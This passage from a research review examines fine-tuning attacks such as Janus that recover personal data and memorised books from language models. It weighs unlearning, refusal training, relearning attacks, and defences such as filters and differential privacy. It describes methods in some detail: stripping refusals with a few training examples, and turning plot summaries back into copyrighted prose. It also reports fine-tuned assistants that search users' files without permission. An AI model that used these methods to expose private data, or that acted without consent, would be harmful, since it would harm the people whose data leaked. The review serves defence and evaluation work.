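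In the same experiment, jailbreaks, reworded prompts and five examples in the prompt all left accuracy at 0.03% or below, while fine-tuning on the full set of unlearned material restored it to 78.21%. Prompts can therefore fail to recover material that fine-tuning, the method Janus uses, can bring back.

Some of this recovery probably came from repairing general damage to the model. Even slightly gentler unlearning cut the same model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep from 65.5% to 6.2%. Such damage would help explain why fine-tuning on enough unrelated text restored most of the lost accuracy.

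Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if fine-tuning restores the material, and catastrophic if the model also loses what it should keep. Ideally, forgetting would be irreversible but not catastrophic. One method seemed to achieve this. It cut accuracy on the unlearned material from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it to only 31.5%. They rightly call this result "seemingly" irreversible, because the test used none of the unlearned material. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance.

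Their measurements also give some support to Chen and colleagues' use of CKA. When CKA stayed near 1, fine-tuning usually restored performance, and when it stayed low, the damage was permanent. But they measured performance on a whole body of text, which is a much broader test than checking whether a model still holds one person's address.

Other work suggests that the form of the data matters as well as its content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies shared sentence structure as a hidden cause of relearning. Janus uses the same template for every person, so its examples match the question's structure as closely as possible. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few samples about hazardous biology also brought back unlearned knowledge of cybersecurity, while irrelevant samples did not. The biology samples can't have contained the cybersecurity answers, but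 they may have restored a general way of responding. Chen and colleagues think something similar happens with the task of giving someone's address.

Training on kept material sometimes recovers unlearned text about as well as training on the unlearned text does. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) attacked several unlearned versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and scored how much of the unlearned TOFU text each could reproduce. For RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of chosen text, the score rose from 0.105 to 0.412 after training on kept material, 0.420 after training on unlearned material, and 0.742 after training on both. A model that had never seen the unlearned text scored no more than 0.081 after any of the three attacks, so the attacks themselves taught very little. This is clear evidence that the text was still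 in the model after RMU.

How quickly a model relearns data is weaker evidence that the data was still stored. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret returned after one to three steps of training directly on it. Any model can eventually learn a secret through such training, and a quick return doesn't prove that the secret was still there. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, provided better evidence because it could still detect the secret perfectly before the retraining.

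### How one person's data affects another's

Even perfectly erasing one person's data can change what a model reveals about others. In experiments described in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, researchers inserted Enron addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and trained GPT-2 XL on the result. They then used 25,000 prompts to see which addresses the model would output.

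To find out why some addresses appeared late, researchers repeated the relevant stage of training for 177 of them, leaving out the text that contained the same names. All but 10 stopped appearing, so later text about other people had helped the model produce them, though some may still have been guesses.

Adding people's data had a similar effect. The researchers trained ten models on progressively larger sets of addresses, with each set including the previous one. The model trained on all the addresses revealed more than seven times as many from the first tenth as the model trained on only that tenth.

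Removing data caused leaks too. The team deleted every address the model had revealed and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on the remaining data. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it revealed others that the old one had not. After four rounds of this, the same prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, and retraining without any deletions exposed fewer, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the effect. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses relatively high probability. Honouring one person's deletion request can therefore expose somebody else, even when the developer retrains without the data.

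### What a convincing test would include

A convincing test of erasure needs a comparison model that never saw the data. The tester runs the same fine-tuning attack on both models and calculates

excess recovery = recovery from the unlearned model − recovery from the comparison model

This subtracts correct guesses and anything the attack itself teaches. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, the strongest attack gives an excess of 0.742 − 0.071 = 0.671 for RMU. For a method that deletes the weights most specific to the unlearned text, the excess is only 0.104 − 0.071 = 0.033. That is close to the ideal, but this second model was badly damaged before the attack, scoring 0.384 for general usefulness against 0.596 for the comparison model, and a model with that much damage can resist relearning without having unlearned anything selectively.

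The attacker's training data should exclude the targets, and at least some targets should be impossible to guess, such as random numbers. The tester should also try several kinds and amounts of data, including other people's records in the same template. If Xu and colleagues had used only a small amount of unrelated text, they would have seen almost no recovery from a model that was easy to restore.

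An unlearning method could also look more robust because it had forgotten less to begin with, leaving less for the attack to recover. To avoid this, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at points where they have forgotten almost the same amount. It then measures recovery on items the attacker has not trained on.

Tests of what the model should keep need to include material closely related to what was removed. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text and about 100-fold on text from the same fields that it was supposed to keep, but did not change on Wikipedia. For personal data, the equivalent check would cover other people in the same archive. It should also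 look for addresses the model had not revealed before.

Retraining a large commercial model for every test would be far too expensive. A developer could instead plant invented records in the training data, keep a matching set out of it, and later unlearn the planted records. If an attack then recovered no more of the planted records than of the held-out ones, the unlearning method would have passed the test for that kind of data. Real personal data may be harder to remove because it can be scattered across many documents in different forms.

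## What the attack means for fine-tuning services

When a commercial chat model such as GPT-3.5 fails to give someone's address, it may contain the address but refuse to output it, or it may not contain the address. GPT-2 did not raise this question because it had no refusal training. The difference matters to a provider because, if the model does contain the address, the refusal protects that person only as long as the model keeps refusing.

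### Refused or removed

Refusal training teaches a model how to respond to certain requests. It doesn't delete private data from the weights, and a little fine-tuning can undo the training. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes an experiment in which ten training examples costing less than $0.20 made GPT-3.5 comply with requests for malware and hate speech. Ten examples can't teach a model to program, so GPT-3.5 must already have had that ability.

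A Janus attacker who uploads ten questions about email addresses, each with a direct answer, also trains the model to answer instead of refusing. If GPT-3.5 still held the other addresses in usable form, stopping the refusals would be enough to expose them, and the attack would not be recovering forgotten data.

Chen and colleagues report that a jailbreak they tried on GPT-3.5 got past the refusal every time and produced an address 83.4% of the time, but every address was wrong. This looks like good evidence that fine-tuning did more than lift a refusal.

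But a jailbroken chat model may not answer as it would have before its chat training. It may invent a plausible address where the original model would have given the real one. A better test would ask the same questions of a version of GPT-3.5 with no chat or refusal training. If that version gave the right addresses, fine-tuning had only uncovered them. Chen and colleagues tested no such version, so even if we set aside the problem of guessing, we can't tell from the GPT-3.5 experiment whether fine-tuning restored forgotten addresses or only stopped the model from refusing to give them.

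### The providers' response

Chen and colleagues found no effective defence against Janus at OpenAI or at Microsoft's Azure AI Studio. Azure required at least 100 training examples for LLaMA-2, but the training cost less than $20. Queries cost $0.00067 per 1,000 tokens, so a thousand questions and answers at 50 tokens each would add about three cents in token charges.

The team reported its findings to both companies, and OpenAI acknowledged the results on GPT-3.5. In the article that the Oman Observer reprinted, an OpenAI spokesperson said that safe fine-tuning was very important to the company and added, "We train our models to reject requests for private or sensitive information". Fine-tuning weakens that protection. On its website, OpenAI compared its models to a person who has read a book, set it down and no longer has access to the text. The comparison offers limited reassurance because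 some people can recite what they have read.

### Later extraction from commercial models

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models to go back to continuing whatever text they receive. Each of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples used the first four to six tokens of a passage as the user's message and the full passage as the reply. They then prompted the fine-tuned model with 1,000 five-token snippets from Wikipedia. To find memorised text, they searched 9 terabytes of web data for matches of at least 50 tokens with the model's output, excluding anything from the fine-tuning passages.

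Before fine-tuning, 0.29% of GPT-3.5's outputs contained such a run. Fine-tuning on passages from a public dataset raised this to 10.23%, and fine-tuning on passages the team had already extracted from ChatGPT by other means raised it to 23.73%. The fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

Automated tools found phone numbers or email addresses in only three outputs from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4. But the prompts contained no requests for contact information, so these counts are a poor guide to what an attack aimed at particular people would recover.

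Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, extracted far longer texts. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise the plot of each, and trained models to turn the summaries back into the original prose. They gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 answers to each. Their main score is the share of a book's words covered by runs of at least five words that match any of the answers, excluding phrases already in the summary.

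Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.36% of a book. Afterwards, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to extract books by more than 30 other authors. These percentages somewhat overstate the attack's success, because most of the matching words came from runs of only five to nine words. But in the most extreme case, Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, GPT-4o produced 68.9% of the book in runs of more than 50 words, which guessing can't explain.

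Both teams also compared the versions of Llama models that Meta released with and without chat training, a comparison the Janus paper lacks.

| Model | Measure | Without chat training | With chat training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | Outputs containing memorised text | 9.64% | 0% | 3.71% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | Share of a book reproduced | up to 92.0% | 10.5–24.5% | 49.7–80.3% |
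| GPT-3.5 | Outputs containing memorised text | 4.76% (Instruct version) | 0.29% | 23.73% |

In both Llama models, chat training hid text that the weights still held, and fine-tuning on other text uncovered much of it. The GPT-3.5 result is harder to interpret. The fine-tuned model produced far more memorised text than the Instruct version, a related model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions but not to chat, so fine-tuning may do more than undo chat training. But the Instruct version also had some tuning, which may have hidden text too.

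A model can keep memorized text hidden without refusing to answer. When Liu and colleagues gave the original GPT-4o their plot summaries, it wrote new prose that fitted the plot. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 that invents email addresses could be doing much the same thing, so its wrong answers are weaker evidence of forgetting than Chen and colleagues suppose.

### From famous books to private addresses

To test why the extraction works, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on different texts and tried to extract Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the pretraining data, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories had little effect. The team concludes that the fine-tuning text must overlap with the pretraining text, which is also an assumption of the Janus attack. This is plausible, but the comparison used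 only one target book, and the machine-written stories differed from Woolf's novels in style as well as in being new to the models. Li and colleagues also recovered more email addresses after fine-tuning on pairs about invented people, which suggests that overlap may not be necessary.

The book experiments make the central claim of Janus more believable. They show that training a model on one part of its pretraining data can make it reproduce another part, even in much newer models than GPT-3.5 and with text that a model could not realistically guess. They don't show that the same is true of a private person's address, which may appear in the pretraining text only once, whereas a famous novel may appear many times, in full and in quotation. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of ratings on the website Goodreads and how much of it they could extract. In their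 list experiment, Hu and colleagues never recovered a pair of names that had appeared only once.

The book results may also matter for providers in court. In 2025, judges in two American cases, over Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, accepted training on books as fair use, partly because nobody had shown that the models reproduced the books. Liu and colleagues argue that a developer whose safeguards fail this easily could find it harder to claim fair use.

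### Information from the user's own files

Fine-tuning can also make a model leak information that was never in its training data. An assistant with access to someone's email and calendar has to judge what to share and with whom. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that harmless training can ruin this judgement.

The researchers generated 3,000 office tasks, each with two equally useful responses. In one response the assistant asked permission before looking through emails or files, and in the other it looked without asking. They tested the fine-tuned models on 493 scenarios about whether to share something. Models trained to look without asking lost an average of 70.2% of their original accuracy, while those trained to ask lost less than 1.5%. Training on real customer-support conversations reduced two models' accuracy by 17.1% and 18.9% but barely changed their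 scores on a test of harmful behaviour, so an ordinary safety check could miss the problem.

This leak can happen without an attacker. The data comes from the user's files, so removing every address from the pretraining text would not prevent it. Janus would work even on a model that had no access to anyone's files.

### Screening uploads and testing models

By the time OpenAI let selected researchers fine-tune GPT-4, it had a filter for uploaded datasets. Pelrine and colleagues submitted two of the Janus datasets that had worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-2. The filter rejected both but failed to stop most of the other attacks they tried.

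Janus should be fairly easy to screen for, because its training data is a list of people and their personal data. But a company that wants a model to fill in forms or route messages might upload a very similar list, so a filter that blocked every such list would also block ordinary customers. A provider could also search its pretraining text for the uploaded pairs, which outsiders can't do. Even then, a match would be weak evidence of an attack, since many companies publish their employees' addresses.

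The book attack is much harder to catch, because Woolf's novels are harmless and turning a plot summary into prose is a normal job for a writing assistant. The danger is what the training uncovers elsewhere in the model, which nobody can see by reading the upload. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the resulting model may look harmless in tests, too. Filters also did badly in a related setting, where outsiders contribute to a company's training set. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, found that the best filter scored 0.378 out of 1 at spotting planted examples.

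Providers' published checks focus on harms other than leaks of personal data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the newest models its customers could fine-tune, describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft scans the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks it if it produces too much such content. Personal data is not on the list, so a model that recited people's addresses could pass. When customers use its OpenAI models, Microsoft applies default filters that also cover protected material and attacks hidden in prompts. These filters might catch a copied chapter, but an email address fits none of the listed categories.

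According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company's evaluations cover a broad range of safety categories, and customers should also run their own. OpenAI's evaluations can be inconsistent. In a forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed after training on a dataset that had previously passed.

### Services available in December 2026

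OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that made Janus practical. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On 2 July it stopped new training for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will end new training for everyone else. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Customers who can still train models can do so with as few as ten examples, the number that Chen and colleagues used on GPT-3.5.

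Closing the service is a much stronger defence than screening, since an attacker who can't train the model can't run the attack. But there are other ways to fine-tune a large model. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI models and open ones, including Mistral's, through its Foundry platform. For their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues trained Gemini-2.5-Pro through Google's interface and DeepSeek-V3.1 through Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab. Anyone with enough hardware can also download an open model and fine-tune it privately, so no provider sees the training data or the answers.

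### Defences beyond screening

Chen and colleagues suggest restoring refusals after each fine-tuning job, though they expect this to be expensive because it needs a lot of human labelling. Restoring refusals would make the attack harder but would leave the data in the model. If fine-tuning had already made forgotten addresses available again, jailbreaking the repaired model might reveal more than jailbreaking the original.

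An output filter sits outside the model, so fine-tuning can't remove it. Google has one for copied text. Gemini-2.5-Pro often gave Liu and colleagues an empty response with a notice naming the book the blocked text came from. The filter blocked some passages from Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, but the team still extracted 41.6% of the book in runs of more than 50 words.

Email addresses are harder to filter because they are short and have many legitimate uses. Blocking all of them would make a model useless for much office work. Blocking only the addresses that appear in the pretraining data would require the provider to keep a searchable list of the personal data it is trying to protect.

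Removing personal data before pretraining avoids these problems, because fine-tuning can't recover data the model was never trained on. Chen and colleagues call retraining on clean data the fundamental solution but consider it too expensive for existing models. The expense is less of an objection for future models, because a developer that pretrains a replacement from scratch can clean the text first. That opportunity can come fairly soon, as OpenAI is retiring the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 after 21 months. Software can find most email addresses by their format but would struggle more with a sentence that mentions where somebody lives, especially if the developer wants to keep such facts about public figures. Unlearning is the obvious alternative for data already in a model, but many current methods leave the data recoverable.

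Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. In the usual method, the developer caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. If D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, M is the training procedure and O is any set of possible models, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The guarantee still holds after later fine-tuning, as long as the fine-tuning doesn't use the protected record. Refusals and upload filters offer no comparable guarantee. Chen and colleagues note that this protection may make the model less capable.

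The guarantee also covers individual records, and one person may appear in many. If ε is 0.1 and we ignore δ, adding one email to the training data can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. If the same address appears in 50 emails, their combined limit is e^5, or about 148, which is hardly any protection. To protect a person, the developer would have to treat everything about them as one record, which is very difficult when the text comes from all over the web.
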